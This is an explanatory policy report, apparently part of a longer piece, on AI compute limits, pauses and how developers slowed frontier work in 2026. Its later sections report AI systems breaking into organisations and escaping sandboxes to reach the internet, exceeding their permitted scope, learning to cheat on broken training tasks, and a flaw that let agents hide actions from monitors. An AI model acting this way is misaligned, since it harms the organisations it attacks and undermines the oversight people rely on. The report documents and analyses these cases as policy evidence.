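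In their Mint article, the three Berkeley researchers list other weaknesses. Leaders in Washington and Beijing may lack the patience. Governments would need a thorough census of existing chips and strict monitoring of chip factories. The companies that owned the approved models could become monopolists unless regulators prevented it.

Inference-only chips could also help people look for better training methods by running thousands of copies of an approved model as AI researchers. Holliday is right that these copies couldn't train their successor on the same chips, but their ideas could make any hidden training chips more productive. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends checking that models capable of forbidden research aren't doing it. But inference takes relatively few chips, so inspectors could be confident only if they monitored virtually every relevant cluster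 in the world.

### How better methods wear a limit down

The greatest weakness of any compute limit is algorithmic progress. Carlsmith, like Scher and colleagues, relies on a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, close to a threefold improvement each year. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from five to 14 months, or about a 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold improvement each year.

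The table shows how this affects a training run that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today. The first row covers the case where a limit slows research well below its past rate, and the last covers the case where AI systems speed it up.

| Improvement per year | FLOP needed after five years | Years until the run fits under 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 11.4 |
| 1.8-fold | 5 × 10²⁴ | 7.8 |
| 3-fold | 4 × 10²³ | 4.2 |
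| 5.3-fold | 2.4 × 10²² | 2.8 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 × 10²² | 2.6 |

The hidden site with 1,000 chips would need about 40 years to match a frontier run. After four years of threefold progress a year, it could match that same run in six months.

The coalition could lower its limit each year to keep up. At the threefold rate, the limit would have to fall from 10²⁴ FLOP to 4 × 10²¹ after five years, and the 16 chips that anyone may own unmonitored could then exceed it in about a week. The coalition would have to reduce that number too, and eventually it would be inspecting home computers. Scher and colleagues think that would be wrong even if it were possible.

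They would therefore restrict the research itself. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, so governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence about the rest. Progress can also jump suddenly above its average rate. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of normal progress. A coalition would expect its limit to erode gradually, but it might have no warning of another invention that large.

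The main reply to these figures is that a compute limit would also slow algorithmic progress. Researchers find better methods by training many models and comparing them, and a limit would leave fewer people and chips for that work. Carlsmith expects progress to slow for this reason, but adds that AI systems doing research could speed it up. Nobody has observed either effect under a real limit, so the first and last rows of the table are both guesses.

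The figures also describe how soon somebody could reproduce a present frontier model, not a superintelligence. A superintelligence that would take 10²⁹ FLOP with today's methods would fit under the 10²⁴ limit after about ten and a half years if the compute needed falls threefold a year, and after about six and a half if it falls sixfold. One that would take 10²⁷ FLOP would fit after a little over six years at the slower rate and less than four at the faster one.

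Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could be fairly confident of preventing catastrophic AI for at least a few years, but that secret research might make a pause of several decades impossible. A country can look for its rival's data centres, but he worries that making sure no small team anywhere was working on better methods would require a surveillance system much more frightening than chip inspections. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* makes a more modest case for those inspections. They can't prevent people from discovering a method in secret, but they can prevent anyone from using it on monitored chips, and the monitored sites would include all the largest data centres under most plausible agreements.

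A pause can become fragile even if everybody complies. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that if countries keep buying chips during a pause, a government that later cheats will catch up with the best existing model sooner. Suppose a secret project starts with 1% of the compute used to train that model. If better methods make its compute three times as effective each year, it catches up in 4.2 years. If its stock of chips also doubles every year, it catches up in 2.6 years. The hardwired pause has an advantage here because it would stop production of the chips that such a project needs.

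Developers can also get better results by using more compute after training. They can have a model reason for longer or try a problem many times and pick the best attempt. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that this could let a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP do something that would otherwise require a model trained with 10²⁶, and finds that existing legal thresholds don't account for this extra compute. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws based on the scale of training would weaken if progress came from other sources. A regulator could also limit the compute used to run models, but that would restrict the ordinary uses of AI that most proposals try to protect.

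A limit would also be much harder to enforce after somebody had trained a dangerous model. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that inspectors would then have to monitor inference as well as training, even on small clusters, and that this might be prohibitively difficult. Supporters of an early halt consider this their most persuasive reason not to wait for proof of danger. A limit could also come too late without anyone noticing, because developers don't always know what a new model can do.

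### How chips have escaped existing controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. It tightened the rules in 2023 because Chinese companies were ordering Nvidia's chips through their foreign affiliates. According to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026), many of these companies then rented computing power from data centres abroad, especially in Southeast Asia. In November 2026 Washington announced that data centres would need a licence to rent Chinese clients more than a certain amount of computing power.

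Smugglers have found other routes. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* reports that Taiwan indicted nine people over servers that had gone to China. It also quotes a lawyer who doubted that the US Commerce Department had the power to regulate remote access, since it has traditionally controlled physical goods.

These leaks don't show that a treaty would fail. The controls are one country's attempt to hold back a rival that has strong reasons to evade them, yet they have had an effect. The Shanghai investor Bob Chen called the latest measures, together with American efforts to stop Chinese companies from copying American models, a short-term "total lockdown". If China joined a treaty, its government would, at least officially, help look for hidden chips.

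The controls may also make the supply chain harder to use for enforcing a limit later, because they give China a reason to build its own. Alibaba's chief executive has announced that the company is training its next models on its own chips. Fithian thinks China is still far from making everything it needs. But if China succeeds, nobody could enforce a limit by stopping sales from the Netherlands or Germany, and China's consent would become even more important.

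### Halting, learning and approving

Carlsmith divides restraint into three jobs: stopping dangerous development ("red-lighting"), continuing safety research while development is stopped, and approving further steps once they are safe enough ("green-lighting"). Most plans deal mainly with the first, but if nobody can do the other two, a pause produces little safety and has no good way to end.

Within one country, a regulator could do all three. Before training a more capable model, a company would submit evidence that it could do so safely, and the regulator would approve or reject it. The company's rivals would never see the evidence. The regulator wouldn't need to own powerful AI, just as the Federal Aviation Administration doesn't build the aircraft it certifies.

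Rival states have no such neutral body. Suppose an international panel had to approve any new model the United States wanted to train. The panel would probably need to know how the model worked, and some of its members would be Chinese or might secretly be working for China, so the United States would have to assume that its methods would leak. If China had a hidden project, those methods would speed it up and shorten how long the rest of the pause could safely last. China would have the same worry about American members. A halt is easier to verify, because an inspector can confirm that a cluster isn't training anything without learning how its owner would train a better model.

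Safety research is less of a problem than approval, because governments could publish some results and keep others secret. But knowledge that makes AI safer can also make it more capable, as happened with training on human feedback.

Governments could avoid the secrecy problem by sharing everything. *Agreements Have a Clock* summarises one such proposal, Plan A, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause development in 2035, when AI matches the top human experts, and resume in 2040. Inspectors count the chips, training takes place only in audited clusters, and research is open to both sides. The leading country would give up its advantage in methods, which Carlsmith expects its security services to resist. He also suggests that AI systems might one day examine a rival's evidence and report only whether it met the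 standard, though both governments would first have to trust the AI.

Scher and colleagues would keep the halt in place until the conditions that make AI dangerous have changed. They suggest requiring an alignment research field with years of success and a consensus that its methods work on superintelligence. Carlsmith prefers a separate decision at each new level of capability. Each level would have to meet a standard, which could change if a secret project were catching up. He thinks extremely high standards can be a mistake, because waiting also has dangers.

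They also disagree about how to use a pause. Carlsmith wants AI systems to do much of the safety research. Scher and colleagues call relying on this an irresponsible gamble, since early systems might be too weak to solve the problem or might not be trying to. The study in which AI agents corrected ten kinds of fault gives Carlsmith some support, but only for faults that people can already measure.

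### What restraint would cost

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* gives his reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. But he favours slowing down, and suggested that companies might wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. A pause would hurt his company, but other people with no stake in it share his first two reasons.

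The fear of losing ground is strongest when one country acts alone. Scher and colleagues think an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites an AI Futures Project estimate of about a year. Restraint by one country can even make the world less safe. *Agreements Have a Clock* models two domestic rules, one that caps the risk a developer may take each month and another that delays the use of new AI models for AI research. In the model, these rules reduce the leading country's own chance of causing a catastrophe but increase the global chance when its rival keeps racing.

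A verified pause in both the United States and China would largely answer this objection, because neither would fall behind the other. But *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Amodei conceded in September that a verifiable limit between the two countries might not be achievable. Even a successful agreement could reduce a democratic country's lead if it had to share its methods to get new models approved. Carlsmith thinks people who worry about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this.

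He is more worried about concentrated power. An organisation strong enough to stop the most profitable research in the world could abuse that strength, particularly if it also ran the only project allowed to continue or if one country used military superiority to enforce the rules. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse. They think that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. This is a strong argument against an unregulated race, but it doesn't show that a permanent inspectorate would be safe. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies and giving their powers an expiry date, but a violator could then wait for those powers to expire.

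A pause would also delay new medicines and economic growth. People would lose less than under a ban on AI, because they could keep using existing models, and Scher and colleagues would also allow specialised systems such as self-driving cars. But if only a superintelligence could cure ageing, many people would die waiting for it. Bostrom argued in 2026 that whether a delay is worthwhile for people alive today depends on how quickly the risk falls, and that a delay of more than a few years generally isn't, even if the initial risk is as high as 99%.

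Suppose that each year of waiting exposes the average person to a 0.75% chance of dying that a safe superintelligence would have prevented. If safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by four percentage points in the first year, two in the second, one in the third and half a point in the fourth, people should wait three years and then build it. Carlsmith replies that this calculation ignores future generations. He puts the other threats to humanity's whole future, such as engineered pandemics, at about 0.1% a year. Compared with that risk, the half-point reduction in the fourth year is well worth waiting for, and so are the reductions in the next two years if they keep halving.

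Finally, progress could jump when the limit ended. If the world's stock of chips had doubled every year for five years while methods became three times as efficient each year, developers could start again as if they had nearly 8,000 times as much compute. Society would have had no experience of the models in between, and safety researchers would have tested their methods only on much weaker ones. The hardwired pause would reduce this danger by phasing out the old training chips. Better methods would still accumulate. A coalition that approved one step at a time could limit how many of them developers used at once, but if the agreement broke down suddenly, developers could use them all.

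## What happened when AI developers tried to slow down

No treaty limits the training of frontier models, so each developer has had to decide whether to slow down while its rivals were free to carry on. Their conduct from March 2023 to December 2026 is the closest thing to a test of the claim that competition makes restraint impossible. In 2023 the leading laboratories turned down a public request to pause. Anthropic then promised to pause under certain conditions and later weakened the promise. But in the second half of 2026, after AI agents had broken into real companies, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their most valuable work.

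### Two public appeals

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and to include every key developer. They wanted the laboratories to use the time to write shared safety rules that outside experts would audit. If the laboratories didn't agree to pause quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Bengio, Russell and Musk.

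None of the leading laboratories agreed to the pause. Google announced in May that it was training a new model, Gemini, and in July Musk announced his own AI company, xAI. OpenAI's case is less clear. Altman said in April that the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time, but he was describing its existing plans, not joining the pause. An outsider couldn't have known whether a laboratory was pausing or was between training runs.

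Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. The models were too weak to act as agents or deceive anyone, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair point about alignment research but a weaker objection to the rest of the letter, because companies and governments could have set up auditors and safety rules without waiting for stronger models, and they were still working on both in late 2026.

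The Future of Life Institute tried again in October 2025 with the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories ranged from Hinton and Bengio to Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. They called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. The 2023 letter had named a model and a number of months, so it was clear that the laboratories had ignored it. A company could carry on with its current work without clearly defying the 2025 statement, because superintelligence didn't exist yet.

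The institute published the statement alongside its own poll of 2,000 American adults. About 64% thought nobody should build superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or that nobody should ever build it, and about 5% wanted fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for a ban, and "until it is proven safe" is an easy condition to agree with. The poll is good evidence that few Americans are eager for superintelligence, but it didn't measure how much they would give up to prevent it.

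### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a more specific commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels by the harm they could do, much as biologists sort laboratories by the germs they handle, and set safeguards for each level. Anthropic would test a model whenever its effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold, and at least every three months, including during training. If a model reached a level whose safeguards weren't ready, the company would stop training it or hold back its release until they were.

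A promise like this gives a company a reason to build safeguards early, because unfinished safeguards delay the product. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than its earlier models, because it couldn't rule out that the model would help somebody make a weapon of mass destruction. The company had finished the safeguards, so it didn't need to pause.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. It kept the risk reports and added published plans for safety work, but it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It reasoned that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose the chance to study the most capable models.

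That may be true, but it takes away most of the promise's value. American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have the lead that would oblige it to pause. A binding promise was supposed to withstand pressure from rivals, but that pressure is now a reason for not keeping it. A month earlier, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had complained in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that an essay by Amodei committed the company to racing because others would go ahead regardless.

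In June 2026 Anthropic said it would slow down if every rival did the same. The software blog Tech Trenches, in *Same Song, New Ticker*, calls this a pledge that "never has to be kept", because at least one rival will always refuse. But in a stag hunt, a game where players do best by cooperating only if everyone else cooperates too, each player wants to hear such a promise from the others. A conditional promise could be useful if enough companies made it and somebody could check who was keeping it.

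### The pauses of 2026

The first delay of the year to set a company back was to a release. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and that Amodei later said this had probably lost the company a significant part of a several-month lead. From July, companies also began to interrupt training.

| When | Developer | What it stopped | Trigger | Length | What followed |
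|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Training to prepare its latest models for release | The attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks | Largest planned run waited until 28 August |
| Announced 31 August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and riskier training tasks | Its models broke into three organisations during tests | Several weeks | New models kept coming out |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet | 11 days | Training resumed on 1 October |
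| Reported 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model didn't reliably stay within its permitted scope in tests | No end date | OpenAI shelved the release |
| November | Anthropic | First stage of training for its next model | No single incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks | Due to start in January 2027 |

Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, reported that OpenAI introduced new security controls and paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to complete tasks through trial and correction, for two weeks. Anthropic had a similar reason to interrupt some of its training tasks. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) quotes Amodei admitting that imperfect filtering of broken training environments contributed to Anthropic's own incidents.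 A model that practises on an impossible task can learn to cheat, so removing such tasks addresses a cause of the misbehaviour as well as its effects.

OpenAI's September pause was broader and has ended. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) explains that a research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of its own AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, restricted network access and improved its monitoring before restarting training. It announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after the event.

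Eleven days were therefore long enough to find and repair serious faults, which is an argument for even short pauses. But most of the repairs made it harder for a model to get out without changing whether it would try. Outsiders also couldn't confirm that the repairs worked. The day before OpenAI's announcement, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they said they hadn't verified this.

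OpenAI reacted differently to GPT-6.1 Astra, giving up the planned product because of how it behaved in tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Reuters. That was a commercial sacrifice, and it protects customers, but it does less about the danger inside the company, where an unreleased model can keep running. The attack on Hugging Face had come mainly from a research model that OpenAI never sold.

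Anthropic's delay in November was the only one in the table that didn't follow a particular incident. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company mainly wanted time to protect the new model's weights (its parameters, which a thief could copy) and improve its alignment. Anthropic said it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. It also held back the general release of some newer models until it became better at detecting misuse.

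Anthropic continued smaller-scale internal research and development during the delay, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). *Страх от загуба на контрол*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno, reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing top models after September and said they meant to slow their work, not stop it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

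The more basic problem, according to Tech Trenches, is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts. The blog accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, because the company mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. But Anthropic still decides alone when its security and alignment work is good enough to continue. Altman's remark about GPT-5 illustrated the same problem in 2023. Independent evaluators working inside the company could largely solve it.

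None of the companies stopped all its development, and OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total. These cases refute the strongest claim about competition, that no company can stop training while its rivals continue. They don't show that a company would stop for a year, or for a danger that hadn't yet embarrassed it. Investigators, customers and politicians were watching OpenAI after July, so it may have paused partly to protect its reputation.

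### Whether rivals gained

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but it didn't give a figure. It also complained that it had to make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories kept to similar standards.

No public evidence shows that a rival overtook OpenAI because of the pause, though rivals did release models around that time. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into the pause. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and claimed that the last of them ranked first on an index of coding agents. Companies start training such models long before release, so these launches would probably have happened anyway. If two companies are three months apart,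 11 days is about an eighth of the gap.

Anthropic's six weeks would be nearly half of such a gap, and Amodei called the delay "very substantial". The company's shares rose by about 5% on the day of his announcement, but that is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay. Tech Trenches concludes that the market didn't see it as a cost, but notes that funds had to buy the shares that day because the company was joining a major index. Anthropic had also disclosed the delay in its prospectus, so investors could have taken it into account before the shares started trading.

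In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the forecaster Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project reports that in his group's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is probably this small mainly because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay and then use the improvements in the postponed run. Amodei expects continued smaller-scale research to make up for some of the delay but by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

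If Lifland is roughly right, pausing a single training run slows the developer less than it seems to, and also protects the public less. Reassigning staff may matter more. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from building capabilities to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 others. A hundred people working for six weeks do about eleven and a half person-years of work, and if they stay in their new jobs, the benefit will continue after training resumes.

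Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model in research that makes future models more capable, but it can use it for safety and security work. The wait applies to each new generation, so the delays add up. If a dangerous capability is four generations away and research runs at half speed during each wait, the waits would delay that capability by 28 days, or seven per generation.

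Lifland's estimates are similar. If Anthropic kept up 14-day waits as AI progress accelerated, he expects they would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians from very wide ranges, and the figures for the longer waits generously assume that, from January 2027, the wait applies to every small improvement in a model. The rule also depends on Anthropic's judgment about which work counts as safety research.

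### Amodei's two essays

Amodei took the phrase for his policy from a movement among people who build these systems. His September essay linked to *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that employees had published in July 2026. He wrote that he was convinced because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, as it helped to build its successors, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that in six to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

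He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would let independent evaluators work inside it with roughly the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to improve alignment.

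Infobae pointed out that Anthropic committed to taking only the first step on its own, and that step lets outsiders watch the company but doesn't slow it down. Slowing down depended on others, and American competition law might prevent rivals from agreeing to it without the government's permission. This criticism was right in September but became weaker in November, when Anthropic postponed a training run without waiting for anyone else.

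Other developers quickly agreed with Amodei in general terms. Altman wrote that he too wanted to pace the frontier and that OpenAI would accept evaluators on the same terms, and Musk wrote "Dario is right." Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, also expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk fully endorsed the plan. Altman's promise about evaluators was the only specific commitment in either reply.

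Even that promise has been hard to keep. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz calls it an excellent commitment but says neither company has given evaluators everything an employee can see, partly because both want to protect trade secrets. Evaluators with less access may still confirm that a training run hasn't started, but they would find it harder to confirm that nobody is using a new model for forbidden research.

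Opponents thought Amodei was asking for too much. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argued that large companies can afford to comply with rules that would hold back new competitors. It also noted that OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model in 2019, when Amodei was its research director, over fears that now look exaggerated. That mistake is a reason to examine Amodei's newer warning carefully. But unlike the fears about GPT-2, the newer warning rests partly on an incident, documented by outside investigators, in which an AI model broke into another company.

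His second essay, on 30 November, turned the plan into a proposal for American law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build and govern AI. He wants the law to require risk assessments, outside tests, resident evaluators, and a wait before a much more capable model can help build the next one. It would also let the government block a model that crossed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he proposed no values for these thresholds, and that he presented Anthropic's own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

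Amodei believes that competition can also spread good practices, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in it. OpenAI copied the evaluator promise, which fits his account. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic also encourages others to race towards superintelligence, and that Anthropic's standards are still far too low. Amodei admits that being ahead gives the company more influence but also speeds up the field.

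A few hours after the essay appeared, OpenAI proposed limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Developers would need to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, starting with proof that people could still monitor the model.

OpenAI suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next fragment of text. A model that always gives the correct fragment a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of eight. A shared measure would make developers' promises easier to compare, and OpenAI published its own progress on it as a first step. But perplexity mostly reflects the first stage of training. A model can become more capable through trial and correction, or by reasoning for longer, without improving its score, so OpenAI would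 also use other tests.

### A pause to open talks with China

Lifland replied to Amodei on 1 December. He welcomed the waiting period and the evaluators but thought they were far from enough. He thinks researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing how to align a superintelligence with high confidence, so making the risk very small will take many years of slower development. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If both are right, the United States can't get enough time from its lead alone, and needs an agreement with China.

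Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. The pause would gain some time and show China that the United States was serious. The two governments would then try to negotiate a slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

If the United States paused for six months of talks that failed, and China kept working at full speed, a nine-month US lead could shrink to three months, leaving less time for caution at the end. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if the United States never pauses, 5% if a pause leads to an agreement, and 25% if it pauses and the talks fail. Pausing then reduces the overall risk if the chance of an agreement is above 25%. If talks could also succeed without a pause, the pause would have to improve their chances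 enough to justify the lost time.

Amodei rejects a pause, partly because he fears that an authoritarian state would get ahead. That reason doesn't apply to a verified pause that includes China, but his other two reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that people can build it safely, would apply even if every country stopped. Mowshowitz asks him to say plainly whether he would want a pause that included everyone. If Amodei would, he and Lifland disagree mainly about diplomacy. If he wouldn't, they disagree about how close researchers are to making superintelligence safe, and an offer from China wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

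Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that people couldn't build AI safely. Mowshowitz doubts that the company would recognise this in time. The incidents of 2026 partly support both views. Anthropic changed its plans after seeing new evidence, but its checks before release had missed the faults that led its models to break into other organisations.

### What governments did

Governments made fewer concessions than the companies. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Amodei says it recommends steps similar to his evaluators. The accord is voluntary, so a company could ignore it without breaking the law, and it doesn't limit the speed of development.

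Trump had already rejected a slowdown, and he did so again in November. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him as opposing "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, though he also said "we have to be careful". (His administration uses the word for AI in general.) Alberto quotes the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, which described Amodei's September essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI and protect American dominance. Amodei had combined his call for cooperation with support for tighter controls on chip exports, which gave the newspaper some grounds for suspicion.

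The United States and China nevertheless agreed to talk. Berkowitz (2026) reported in September, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that a new dialogue would meet by November. According to UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*, its aims include sharing methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping the technology under human control. The two countries also agreed to set up a direct channel to warn each other about serious incidents.

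The clearest result by December came from a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Trump and Xi agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. No written statement from the talks included this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports the Chinese state news agency's account, in which Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Bessent also said the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

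An understanding about military decisions limits how armies use AI, but not how capable companies make it. The channel for reporting incidents is closer to what Lifland wants, because governments that share bad news may learn to trust each other more. But neither government has offered to slow down if the other does, so nobody has yet tested whether they could agree to it.

Some members of Congress want to go much further than either Trump or Amodei. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause in advanced AI development and said it can't wait until 2027. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Trump could veto any bill it passes, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both houses.
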